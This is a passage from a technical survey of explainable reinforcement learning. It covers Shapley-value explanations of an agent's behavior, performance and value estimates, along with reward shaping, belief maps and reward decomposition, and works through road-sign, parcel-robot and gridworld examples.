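This matters more if developers use people's questions to improve an agent. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) applies the review to a person working with an AI teammate, and proposes using the transcript of their exchange with the review tool to update the agent's policy. A dispatcher might use such a tool to ask about a robot that got stuck in a doorway, and the developers could then fix the problem. If the robot also took a slightly longer route on every delivery,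 that might never come up in the transcript.

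## Theory: what an explanation of each element must specify

Beechey and colleagues' framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), specifies what a correct explanation must contain when it uses Shapley values to divide credit among state features. We can't learn this from watching people question an agent, which shows only what they want to know.

### How Shapley values share credit

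Lloyd Shapley published the rule behind these values in 1953. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members. Two large parties have 49 seats each, a small party has 2, and members always vote with their party. A bill needs 51 votes, so no party can pass one alone, but any two parties can. Each party's Shapley value is therefore 1/3, even though the small party has only 2 seats.

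If the parties back a bill one at a time in a random order, the first party never has a majority alone, the second always completes it, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

The general rule needs a characteristic function, w(K), which gives the result that any set of players K would achieve without the others. In the parliament, w(K) is 1 if the parties in K have a majority and 0 if they don't. If F is the full set of n players, the Shapley value of player i is

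$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[w(K \cup \{i\}) - w(K)\bigr]$$

The square brackets contain what player i adds by joining the players in K. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those players come before i. The small party adds something only when it joins one of the large parties. There are two such cases, each with a weight of 1/6, for a total of 1/3.

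Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the difference between the result with everyone and the result with no one.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, a player's share in it is the same weighted sum of the player's shares in those two.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every possible group get equal shares.
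- Nullity: a player who never adds anything gets zero.

Beechey and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that nullity follows from efficiency, linearity and symmetry. A rule that always split the result equally would satisfy all three but still reward players who contributed nothing.

Beechey and colleagues explain an agent by treating the features of a state as the players and the quantity to explain as the result. A feature's share is then the change in that quantity when the feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known.

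### What if the agent did not know a feature?

A policy is defined only for complete states, whereas a parliament has a definite result for every group of parties. If the parcel robot's network takes in two coordinates, a battery reading and the state of a door, it cannot run on the battery reading alone. Calculating a Shapley value therefore requires first deciding what the agent would do, achieve or estimate given only some of the features.

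The decision can change the explanation. Beechey and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and gives the distance to the destination as 10 miles. The car turns right and reaches a second junction, where the arrow points left and the distance is 2 miles. It turns left and arrives.

Suppose two cars both make these turns. Car A uses only the arrow, and turns at random if it can't see one. Car B can use either the arrow or the distance, and turns at random only if it can see neither. As long as the signs are fully visible, the cars behave identically, but the Shapley values for the right turn differ. In car A, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. In car B, each gets 0.25.

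One way to handle missing features is to train a new agent for every possible set of features. Four features would require 16 agents, some of which might learn badly from so little information. The new agents might also behave quite differently from the original agent if it was a poor one. Another option is to feed the original network a special value, such as −1, in place of each missing feature, but the network was not trained to treat −1 as "unknown". Beechey and colleagues avoid the problems of both methods by averaging over the states that the agent visits, which requires no retraining.

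### The three characteristic functions

Each of the three targets needs its own characteristic function. In the formulas below, s is the state under study, K is the set of known features, and $s_K$ denotes the values of those features in s. The term $p^\pi(s' \mid s_K)$ is the probability that the agent is in state s′, given those values. It comes from the steady-state distribution, which is how often the agent is in each state when it follows its policy.

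For behavior, the function is the average probability of the action in all the states that match the known features:

$$w_{\text{behavior}}(K) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_K)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Suppose the parcel robot's battery is at 20% in only two states, and the robot visits them equally often. If it always turns left in one and never in the other, its probability of turning left given only that battery reading is 0.5. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, Beechey and colleagues average the policy's mean angle instead.

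Performance takes a further step, because hiding a feature affects the return only by changing what the agent does. The agent uses the averaged probabilities whenever it is in state s and its normal policy π everywhere else. The characteristic function is the expected return of this altered policy, μ:

$$w_{\text{performance}}(K) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

Because the agent acts normally in all other states, any change in the return must come from what it did not know in s.

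For the value estimate, the function is again an average over matching states, this time of the estimates:

$$w_{\text{estimate}}(K) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_K)\,\hat v^\pi(s')$$

Hiding a feature from a value estimate doesn't change the agent's behavior. For example, a dispatcher who can see a robot's battery reading but not its position has to make a vaguer forecast of its return, but the robot still takes its usual route. Performance is also measured in units of return, but hiding a feature to explain performance changes the robot's actions.

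Beechey and colleagues justify the averages for behavior and value estimates with a result about least squares. Of all the rules that use only the known features, the average comes closest to the full policy, as measured by the mean squared error over the states the agent visits. If m is the average and g is any other rule, the error of g splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(S,a) - g(S_K))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(S,a) - m(S_K))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(m(S_K) - g(S_K))^2\bigr]$$

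No rule can avoid the first part of the error, which arises because the agent acts differently in states that now look the same. The second part disappears only if g equals m. In the battery example, a guess of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 in both states. A guess of 1 has no error in one state but an error of 1 in the other, for an average of 0.5. The same argument applies to value estimates, with $\hat v^\pi(S)$ in place of π(S, a). Beechey and Şimşek later used the result to approximate the averages by training a separate network to minimize this error.

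Given this result, the average summarizes the agent's normal behavior well, but it does not predict what the robot would do if a sensor actually failed. It also does not directly measure performance. A rule that closely matches the agent's action probabilities can still earn a very different return, because squared error gives the same weight to a wrong move at the top of the stairs as to one in an empty hall.

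### The road sign, worked through

The car visits each of its two states equally often. Beechey and colleagues reward it as they do the parcel robot, without discounting, so the return is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 from the first junction and −1 + 10 = 9 from the second. The value estimates are accurate. Turning left at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally long route.

At the first junction, the three characteristic functions and the resulting Shapley values are:

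| What is known | Probability of turning right | Expected return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Arrow (right) | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Distance (10 miles) | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Shapley value of the arrow | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Shapley value of the distance | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

If neither feature is known, the car could be at either junction, and it turns right at only one of them, so its probability of turning right is 0.5. Either feature alone identifies the junction and raises the probability to 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore adds 0.5, and the other adds nothing. The arrow comes first in half of the orders, so it gets ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, as does the distance.

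The expected return is 8 in every row. When the car has less information, it may turn left, but that route is equally short. The sign affects which way the car turns but not the expected return.

An observer who doesn't know which junction the car has reached would estimate a return of 8.5, halfway between 8 and 9. Either the arrow or the distance reveals that the car is at the first junction, further from its destination, which lowers the estimate to 8. The two features share this drop of 0.5, so each gets −0.25.

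At the second junction, the sign does affect the return. Without either feature, the car turns right half the time, drives off the map and gets −1, so its expected return is ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4. Either feature alone raises this to 9, so the two share the gain of 5 and each gets a credit of 2.5. In the explanation of behavior, each gets +0.25 for the left turn, the same as for the right turn at the first junction. The explanations of behavior alone therefore don't show that the second sign is much more important.

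### Conditional and marginal averaging

The distance gets half the credit for the car's right turn, even though the car only follows the arrows, because the averages include only states that the car visits. In those states, a distance of 10 miles always comes with an arrow pointing right. This is conditional averaging, in which the hidden features take only values that fit the known ones.

The alternative, marginal averaging, keeps the known features and fills in the hidden ones from other states, even if the resulting combination never occurs. If only the distance of 10 miles is known, the filled-in arrow points left or right equally often, so the probability of a right turn stays at 0.5 and the distance gets no credit. But this calculation relies on what the car would do at a sign with a left arrow and a distance of 10 miles, which it never encounters.

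Suppose also that the value estimate comes from a formula that uses only the distance. The two methods then give these Shapley values at the first junction:

| | Arrow, conditional | Distance, conditional | Arrow, marginal | Distance, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning right | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated return | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

Marginal averaging reveals that the arrow controls the turn and the distance controls the estimate. Conditional averaging treats the two features identically.

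Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal averaging is the right choice. Their simplest example is a program with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs the first and ignores the second. If the inputs are always equal and both happen to be 1, conditional averaging gives the ignored input a credit of 0.25, while marginal averaging gives it zero. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so an explanation should describe what happens when someone sets certain inputs and leaves the rest to vary as usual. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation this is an intervention, and it leads to marginal averaging. The argument concerns only causes inside the program, so it doesn't depend on knowing what causes what in the outside world.

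Beechey and colleagues reply that when features depend on each other, marginal averaging can produce states that do not exist, such as a parcel robot with coordinates inside a wall, and that a policy's output in such states has no clear meaning. They add that neural networks tend to use every input at least a little, so completely ignored features are rare.

The reply about impossible states is strong. The point about ignored features is less convincing, because the problem also affects features that a network barely uses. If the program in the example gave 99% of the weight to its first input and 1% to its second, conditional averaging would still split the credit equally.

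In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22. They describe how Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations of feature values that marginal averaging creates. The explanations made these models look fair.

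Conditional averaging can help expose discrimination because it credits a sensitive feature even when the model uses only a stand-in for it. However, it requires estimating how the hidden features vary for every possible set of known ones. The result also depends on what counts as a separate feature. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one feature changes the others' credit. If the road sign also gave the distance in kilometers, any of the three readings would identify the junction, and each would get a third of 0.5. The arrow's credit would fall from 0.25 to about 0.17, even though the car drove exactly as before.

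Some researchers add causal knowledge about the world. If one feature causes another, a method by Frye and colleagues (2020) can give all the credit to the cause. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. For example, cold weather might affect a parcel robot's route directly, because of ice, and indirectly, by draining the battery. Beechey and colleagues suggest extending SVERL in this direction, but Kumar and colleagues consider the explanation's dependence on how much someone already knows about the causes a significant limitation.

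Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averaging but say their framework works with either method. The choice depends on the question. Marginal averaging suits an engineer who wants to know which inputs the program responds to, provided that it behaves sensibly on unrealistic inputs, while conditional averaging suits someone who wants to know which facts about a situation indicate what the agent will do.

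### What earlier work with SHAP measured

Researchers were applying Shapley values to agents well before this framework, mostly with SHAP, a software package by Lundberg and Lee (2017). SHAP uses conditional averages in theory, but its general-purpose method approximates them with marginal ones, as Janzing and colleagues explain. Beechey and colleagues reviewed this earlier work and asked what the Shapley values meant.

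Several groups used SHAP to explain the action a policy chose, including He and colleagues (2021) for drone path planning and Løver and colleagues (2021) for automatic docking. This is a sound explanation of behavior if the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, but it fails if the action is a choice from a list. For example, if a program numbers left as 0, straight on as 1 and right as 2, an even mix of left and right averages to straight on. Rizzo and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in their work on traffic signals by explaining the probability of each action. But they did not specify which states they averaged over, so the baseline for their numbers is unclear.

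Other groups applied SHAP to the value function. Zhang and colleagues (2020, 2021) did this for emergency control of a power grid, and Schreiber and colleagues (2021) for traffic signals. Their results explain value estimates, so an engineer could learn which grid readings raised the network's estimate of future reward, but not which readings helped the agent keep the grid running. This difference remains even if the estimates are perfect, as in the road-sign example, where the features get −0.25 for the estimate and 0 for the return.

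None of these studies explained performance, because none measured how the return would change if the agent had to act without a feature. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues called the earlier uses of Shapley values "incorrect or incomplete". "Incorrect" is fair for the explanations that average action numbers, but those of continuous actions, action probabilities and value estimates are better described as incomplete. They mislead only readers who think they explain something else.

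### Training an agent to cope with hidden features

Another approach is to train the agent to act on partial information. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Connect Four, a game in which players drop colored pieces into a grid and try to line up four of their own. During training, they hid the colors of a random selection of pieces. The agent could still see which spaces were full, so it could always make a legal move.

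The trained policy can then serve as its own characteristic function. To find out how the agent would act without a piece's color, the researchers hide the color and read the policy's action probabilities, without averaging over other states or inventing impossible boards. They explain the policy rather than the value network because only the policy plays the game after training.

Training with hidden colors made the agent weaker in games where it could see every color. In those games, an ordinary agent won 94% of the time against a standard search program. An agent trained with up to half of the colors hidden won 66%, and one trained with up to all of them hidden won 47%. The explanation therefore describes a different and usually worse agent than the one a developer would otherwise have used.

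Wäldchen and colleagues tested the explanations on 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. An explanation should give the most credit to the three pieces that the move would complete into a line of four. Shapley values calculated only from boards with at least half of the colors visible ranked two or more of these pieces in the top three on at least 75% of the boards. Results were worse when the calculation included boards with fewer visible colors, probably because no move is clearly best when the agent can see almost nothing, and its choices there were essentially random.

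Beechey and colleagues object to limiting how many features the calculation may hide, because a feature's importance may appear only when many others are hidden. For example, if the car could always see at least two of the road sign's three features (the arrow, miles and kilometers), hiding the third would never change its turn, and all three would get zero credit. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the limited method keeps the Shapley axioms of symmetry, linearity and nullity and loses only efficiency, so Beechey and colleagues' further claim that the limit stops the method from satisfying the axioms is too broad. Without efficiency, the credits no longer add up to the full change in the action's probability, but they can still be useful for ranking the features.

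### Averages over a whole policy

An operator can't summarize a whole policy by averaging local explanations of behavior or value estimates. Beechey and colleagues prove that if the average weights each state by how often the agent visits it, every feature's average credit is exactly zero.

The proof relies on a fact about averages. If a school averages the marks in each class and then averages those results, weighted by class size, it gets the same number as averaging all the pupils' marks at once. In the same way, the average of w(K) over all visited states equals the overall average probability of the action, whichever features K contains. Adding a feature to K leaves that average unchanged, so the feature's average contribution is zero.

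In the road sign example, the arrow's credit for turning right cancels out across the two junctions. It is +0.25 at the first and −0.25 at the second, where the arrow makes a right turn less likely. Its credit for the value estimate also cancels out, with −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second. The parcel robot's battery reading, whose contributions at two junctions averaged out to zero, is therefore one case of a cancellation that has to happen in some form in every policy.

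Marginal averaging has the same problem when the states used to fill in hidden features come from the same distribution as the states being explained. Hiding a set of features then has the same average effect over all visited states as hiding all the others instead, so each feature's gains and losses cancel out.

Performance credits, by contrast, don't have to cancel, because the baseline is the return the agent would get from each state if it acted there without any information, rather than an average over the agent's states. The arrow's credit for the return is 0 at the first junction and 2.5 at the second, an average of 1.25. Beechey and colleagues say it is still unclear how useful this average is. The average describes the effect of hiding features in one state at a time, which could be much smaller than the effect of losing a sensor for the whole trip. The global version of their 2023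 performance explanation hides features in every state, which is closer to losing a sensor.

For behavior, an operator could average the absolute values of the credits, which gives 0.25 for the arrow. This measures how much a feature matters but not in which direction. Beechey and colleagues suggest choosing other sets of states, such as particularly important ones. A summary of how the robot behaves when its battery is low would be more specific, and it would not have to be zero.

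### How much the numbers can tell a reader

Even with the right characteristic function, a Shapley value may not answer the question someone had in mind. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values compare the result with an average, which may not correspond to any real situation. In the road-sign example, the baseline for the value estimate is 8.5, but no junction has a value of 8.5. A passenger who asks why the car went right rather than left at this junction does not want a comparison with its average behavior across all junctions.

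People also can't learn from the numbers what to change. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a score equals 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around an average of 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, and x gets a credit of +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would be better, but any change to x would lower the score.

Other critics question whether Shapley values measure importance at all. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the result. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can get zero credit while an irrelevant one gets some. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

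Suppose the parcel robot stops if its battery is low or the door is shut, and all four combinations are equally common. Today the battery is low and the door is open. The low battery alone guarantees that the robot stops, so the door is irrelevant in this sense. Yet the door's Shapley value is −0.125, compared with +0.375 for the battery, because learning only that the door is open makes a stop less likely. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that such results arise because the calculation includes sets of features that it should leave out.

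The door's −0.125 is misleading for someone who wants to know what was enough to stop the robot, but reasonable for someone who wants to know how each fact changes the odds. Zero credit for a relevant feature is harder to defend. The nullity axiom guarantees that a feature with no effect gets zero, but a feature can also get zero because its positive and negative effects cancel. A Shapley value of zero is therefore not enough reason to remove a sensor.

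Beechey and colleagues themselves warn against reading the numbers as causes or as the agent's reasoning. The warning applies to performance too. That calculation follows the consequences of a changed action through the environment, but the link between a missing feature and the changed action is still a statistical average.

A mistake by Beechey and colleagues shows how easily a reader can invent a reason for a result. One of their test problems is a simulated taxi that loses 10 points if it tries to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In 2023, they reported that the taxi's y coordinate contributed more to its performance than its x coordinate, and explained that knowing y kept it from making this error. They later found that they had accidentally swapped the two results and that x contributed more, although their explanation had sounded plausible. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar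 risk in companies, citing a case in which managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions.

Beechey and colleagues show how to test such a reason in the puzzle game Minesweeper. They found that unopened squares with mines under them lowered the agent's expected return, possibly because seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To check this, they calculated how much each square contributed to the probability that the agent would open that same square. The contributions were indeed positive for the unopened squares.

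## Theory: when one explanation carries over to another

An agent's behavior, performance and value estimates are closely connected. Anyone who knows the policy, the environment's dynamics and the reward can calculate the true value of every state. Each value is the average, over the agent's possible actions and their possible results, of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

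$$v^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

There is one such equation for each state, and together they determine all the values. In a DQN agent the connection also runs the other way, because the agent uses its value estimates to choose actions. We might reasonably hope that a good explanation of one target would also explain the others.

However, an explanation contains much less information than the thing it explains. The equation uses the whole policy, while an explanation of one left turn by the parcel robot may consist of four numbers, one for each feature. Whether those numbers help explain anything else depends on what else the reader knows.

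### From behavior to performance

If the agent visits a state only once, an exact formula turns explanations of its behavior there into an explanation of its performance. The formula follows from the characteristic function that Beechey and colleagues use for performance, in which hidden features affect the agent's actions only in the state s being explained. If the agent never returns to s, only its first action changes. After that action, a, it behaves normally, so its expected return is the ordinary action value q(s, a). The expected return with only the features K known is therefore an average of the action values:

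$$w_{\text{performance}}(K) = \sum_a w_{\text{behavior}}(K,a)\,q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $w_{\text{behavior}}(K,a)$ is the probability of action a when the agent knows only the features in K. The action values are the same whatever K contains, so the characteristic function for performance is a weighted sum of the ones for behavior. By the linearity axiom, the Shapley values are the same weighted sum:

$$\phi_i^{\text{performance}} = \sum_a q^\pi(s,a)\,\phi_i^{\text{behavior}}(a)$$

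At the second junction in the road-sign example, turning left has a value of 9 and turning right, off the map, has a value of −1. The arrow's credit is +0.25 for the left turn and −0.25 for the right turn. The formula gives 9 × 0.25 + (−1) × (−0.25) = 2.5, which matches the direct calculation. At the first junction both turns have a value of 8, so the two terms cancel and the result for the arrow is zero.

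To get from behavior to performance, an engineer needs a feature's credit for every available action, not just the one the agent took, plus the value of each action. Suppose that seeing an open door adds 0.3 to the probability that the parcel robot turns left, which has a value of 7. If the door reduces the probability of turning right, which has a value of 5, by the same amount, its credit for performance is 0.3 × (7 − 5) = 0.6. If it instead reduces the probability of driving down the stairs, which has a value of −50, its credit is 0.3 × (7 − (−50)) = 17.1. The door's credit for the left turn is 0.3 in both cases, so that number alone doesn't determine its credit for performance.

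Those values also have to be the true ones. An engineer who used a DQN's estimates instead would get only an estimate of the performance explanation, which would be wrong wherever the DQN gave the wrong difference in value between two actions.

### Why repeat visits break the formula

Beechey and colleagues include a small gridworld that shows what happens when an agent can return to the same state. The rewards are the same as the parcel robot's. From state 1, the best move is east, which leads to the goal in four moves for a return of 6. If the agent tries to go north instead, it stays in state 1 and loses a point. The value of going north once and then behaving normally is therefore −1 + 6 = 5.

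The agent observes its x and y coordinates. The x coordinate alone identifies state 1, but state 1 has the same y coordinate as a second state, where the right move is north.

| What is known | Probability of going east | Average of the action values | Actual expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/7 | 5.14 | 0 |
| y only | 1/3 | 5.33 | 4 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Credit of x | +0.76 | +0.76 | +4 |
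| Credit of y | +0.10 | +0.10 | +2 |

The third column uses the formula, and the fourth uses Beechey and colleagues' definition. The formula gives x eight times the importance of y, but x is really only twice as important.

The formula fails because it lets the agent see everything again after its first move, so an agent that went north by mistake would lose one point and then head east. Under the definition, the features stay hidden every time the agent is in state 1, so it may keep trying to go north. It spends an average of seven turns there if it knows nothing, and three if it knows only y.

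The exact relationship multiplies the expected loss on each visit by the expected number of visits, N(K), with later visits discounted:

$$w_{\text{performance}}(K) = v^\pi(s) - N(K) \sum_a \bigl[\pi(s,a) - w_{\text{behavior}}(K,a)\bigr]\,q^\pi(s,a)$$

When the agent knows none of the features, it loses 6/7 of a point per visit over seven visits, which reduces its return from 6 to 0. When it knows y, it loses 2/3 of a point per visit over three visits, which reduces its return to 4. Because N(K) changes with the known features, no fixed set of weights can convert the credits for behavior into credits for performance. An engineer would also need to know the dynamics to work out how often the agent comes back.

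This matters for real robots, which often pass the same place twice. It matters less if the state includes something that never repeats, such as a clock, but hiding the clock could then affect the explanation in other ways.

### From value estimates to behavior

A technique called reward shaping shows why an explanation of a value estimate may say little about behavior. Designers use it to speed up training by giving an agent extra rewards along the way. In potential-based shaping, they first give every state a score, or potential, Φ(s). For the parcel robot, this might be higher near the destination. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

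$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the extra rewards in potential-based reward shaping never change which policies are optimal. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) state the theorem and its main condition, that the potential must be zero in every state that ends an episode.

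The reason is that the potentials cancel along the way. Suppose the robot makes a delivery in three moves without discounting, and the potentials of the states it passes through are 2, 5, 8 and finally 0. The extra rewards are +3, +3 and −8, which add up to −2. Any other route from the same junction would also have a total of −2, because only the potential of the starting state survives. For an optimal policy, written with a star, the new action values are

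$$q'_*(s,a) = q_*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

At the robot's junction, the values of 7 for left and 5 for right become 5 and 3. Left is still better by 2.

If a final state had a nonzero potential, no later move would cancel it. For example, suppose a designer gave the off-map state in the road-sign example a potential of 20. At the second junction, turning right would then earn −1 + 20 = 19 before subtracting the junction's own potential, compared with 9 for turning left, so the best policy would be to drive off the map.

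Shaping changes the explanation of a value estimate without changing the explanation of behavior. Müller and Kudenko discuss using the optimal values themselves as potentials, which makes the extra guidance as informative as possible. In the road-sign example, the potentials would be 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Every correct turn would then earn a total reward of 0, and both junctions would have a value of 0. At the second junction, the results would be:

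| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value of turning left | 9 | 0 |
| Value of turning right | −1 | −10 |
| Arrow's credit for turning left | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Arrow's credit for expected return | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Arrow's credit for estimated return | +0.25 | 0 |

With the shaped reward, the arrow doesn't help predict the return, because the prediction is always 0. But the car still needs the sign to avoid driving off the map. The explanation of performance stays the same because shaping subtracts the same 9 points from the expected return whichever features the car can see.

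Designers can choose any potential for a state that doesn't end the episode, so they can produce almost any explanation of the estimates without changing the agent's policy. If the potentials were −1 and 1, the two junctions would have values of 9 and 8 instead of 8 and 9, and the arrow's credit at the second junction would change from +0.25 to −0.25. Each of these explanations is correct for its own reward, but someone who read them as explanations of the car's turn would reach three different conclusions about the same car.

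The theorem covers optimal policies, but real agents may stop learning before they find one. Müller and Kudenko trained agents in a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as potentials. Agents whose action values all started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. So in practice, shaping can change the policy an agent ends up with. The inference from value estimates to behavior is still unsafe, because one pair of agents with the same behavior and different value explanations is enough of a counterexample.

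*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for agents that don't always pick the best action. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent gives every action some probability, with more for better actions. Potential-based shaping leaves its policy unchanged too. The paper also shows that the optimal action values contain strictly more information about the reward than either kind of policy does, because a researcher can work out the policy from the values but not the reverse.

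### Explaining the gap between two actions

These results suggest that an explanation of a choice should focus on the difference between two action values. The value of a state measures how good the agent's situation is, but the agent can only choose between the actions available there. If a designer added 100 to the value of every action at the robot's junction, the state's estimated value would rise by 100 and the robot would still turn left.

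Shaping does not affect these differences, because the state's potential appears in both action values and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A feature's credit for q(left) − q(right) is therefore the same with or without shaping. The formula for performance also depends only on differences. The probabilities of all the actions sum to 1, so a feature's credits for them sum to zero, and adding a constant to every action value does not change the result. With two actions, the arrow's credit at the second junction is 0.25 × (9 − (−1)) = 2.5.

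Even a full explanation of the gap doesn't quite explain the action. An agent that always takes the better action behaves the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 10, although the credits for the larger gap may be a thousand times larger. Action values also can't explain a choice between tied actions. Both turns at the first junction have a value of 8, yet the car always turns right, so the reason must be in the rule for breaking ties.

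### From values to expected events

If a robot turned left because left had a value of 7, a person may want to know what that estimate assumes will happen after the turn.

The reward is ambiguous because different rewards can give the same action values. Suppose a move leads to an open door half the time and a shut one the other half. A reward of 10 for an open door and 0 for a shut one gives the same action values as a reward of 5 for both. Skalse and colleagues prove that action values determine the reward except for changes of this kind, which move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

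Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that the expected events are ambiguous as well. In their counterexample, the agent starts in the middle and moves up or down twice. The first move earns nothing, and the second earns 2 if it repeats the first direction or 1 if it reverses it. Both first moves therefore have a value of 2, and so does the starting state. Someone who sees only the starting state's value cannot tell whether the agent is heading for the top or the bottom, so no method that works from that value alone can always give the right answer.

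Yau and colleagues state the theorem for environments with more than one optimal policy, and their example depends on a tie. But a value can be ambiguous even when only one policy is optimal. The robot's value of 7 could mean that the trip always takes three moves. It could also mean that the robot tries a shortcut that works half the time. The trip then takes one move and returns 9 if the shortcut works, or takes five moves and returns 5 if it doesn't.

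An engineer could try to get around the problem by running the agent many times and recording where it goes. Yau and colleagues point out that this shows what the agent does now, while its values reflect what happened during training. The two can differ if the environment has changed, the learning method is biased, or the agent learned from stored experience that wasn't typical. In blackjack, they trained one agent on a small, fixed set of stored experience. It stopped taking cards too early because its learned values gave too much weight to going over 21. Simulated games would have shown how often it actually went over, but not this error. Running the agent is the right way to measure its performance, but explaining its estimates requires another method.

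### Recording expected visits during training

Yau and colleagues' solution is to keep a second record while the agent learns. For each state and action, their "belief map" H holds the number of future visits the agent's estimate assumes to every other state and action, with later visits discounted. After each move, the training program updates the map with almost the same rule as Q-learning uses for the action values:

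$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\bigr]$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Q-learning uses the reward in place of this term.

Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives the action value. For a reliable three-move delivery without discounting, the map contains one visit to each of the three moves, so the action value is −1 − 1 + 9 = 7. The proof is by induction. The map and the values both start at zero, so they agree initially. Each update then makes the same change to both, in visits for the map and in reward for the values, so they continue to agree.

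The proof requires the agent to store its values in a table, start both records at zero, and receive a reward that depends only on the state and action. Neural networks start with random weights, so the first step of the proof fails for them. Yau and colleagues still trained networks to learn the map and found the results informative, but the results aren't guaranteed to match the values exactly.

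The map is also large. An environment with 1,000 states and four actions has 4,000 action values, but its map needs 4,000 entries for each, or 16 million in all. Because the map combines visits from all possible futures, it doesn't show which visits happen on the same trip. If it shows 0.5 expected visits each for the elevator and the stairs, the robot might use one or the other on every trip, or both on half of its trips.

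### Splitting the value by type of reward

A less demanding approach is to track kinds of reward instead of states. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the reward into named types, such as fuel costs and a bonus for landing safely. The agent learns a separate action value for each type and takes the action with the highest total.

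They compare two actions by subtracting one set of values from the other, and call the result a reward difference explanation. Suppose the parcel robot's designers replaced its simple reward with one that had five types:

| Type of reward | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Battery use | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Waiting at doors | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Scraping walls | −6 | 0 | −6 |
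| Noise | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | +2 |

The totals show only that left is better by 2, while the parts show that the robot accepts a serious risk of scraping the wall to save time and power.

With many types of reward, even this can be too much to read. A minimal sufficient explanation includes only the types needed to justify the choice. The disadvantages of turning left add up to 7. Speed alone doesn't outweigh them, but speed and battery use together do, with a total of 8, so these two are the positive reasons. The negative reasons show why both positive ones are necessary. Without the smaller one, the advantage would be only 5, and scraping the wall, at 6, would outweigh it. The short explanation is therefore that turning left is better for speed and battery use, and that both are needed to outweigh the scraping.

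In general, if $\Delta_c$ is the difference for type c and d is the total size of all the disadvantages, the positive reasons are the smallest set M for which

$$\sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

A program can find this set by adding the advantages from largest to smallest until the total exceeds d. If an action is better in every respect, the set is empty.

Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, tried an earlier version on an agent that collects fruit while avoiding lightning. The agent had one type of reward for each of eight fruit locations and another for lightning. In one position, it preferred moving right to moving up. Up was better by a total of 0.20 on four reward types, but right was better by 0.22 on three pieces of fruit, which were enough to explain the choice. In the comparison of right with left, a 0.14 advantage from a single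 piece of fruit outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. One type of reward was sufficient in the vast majority of comparisons.

### When the parts are wrong

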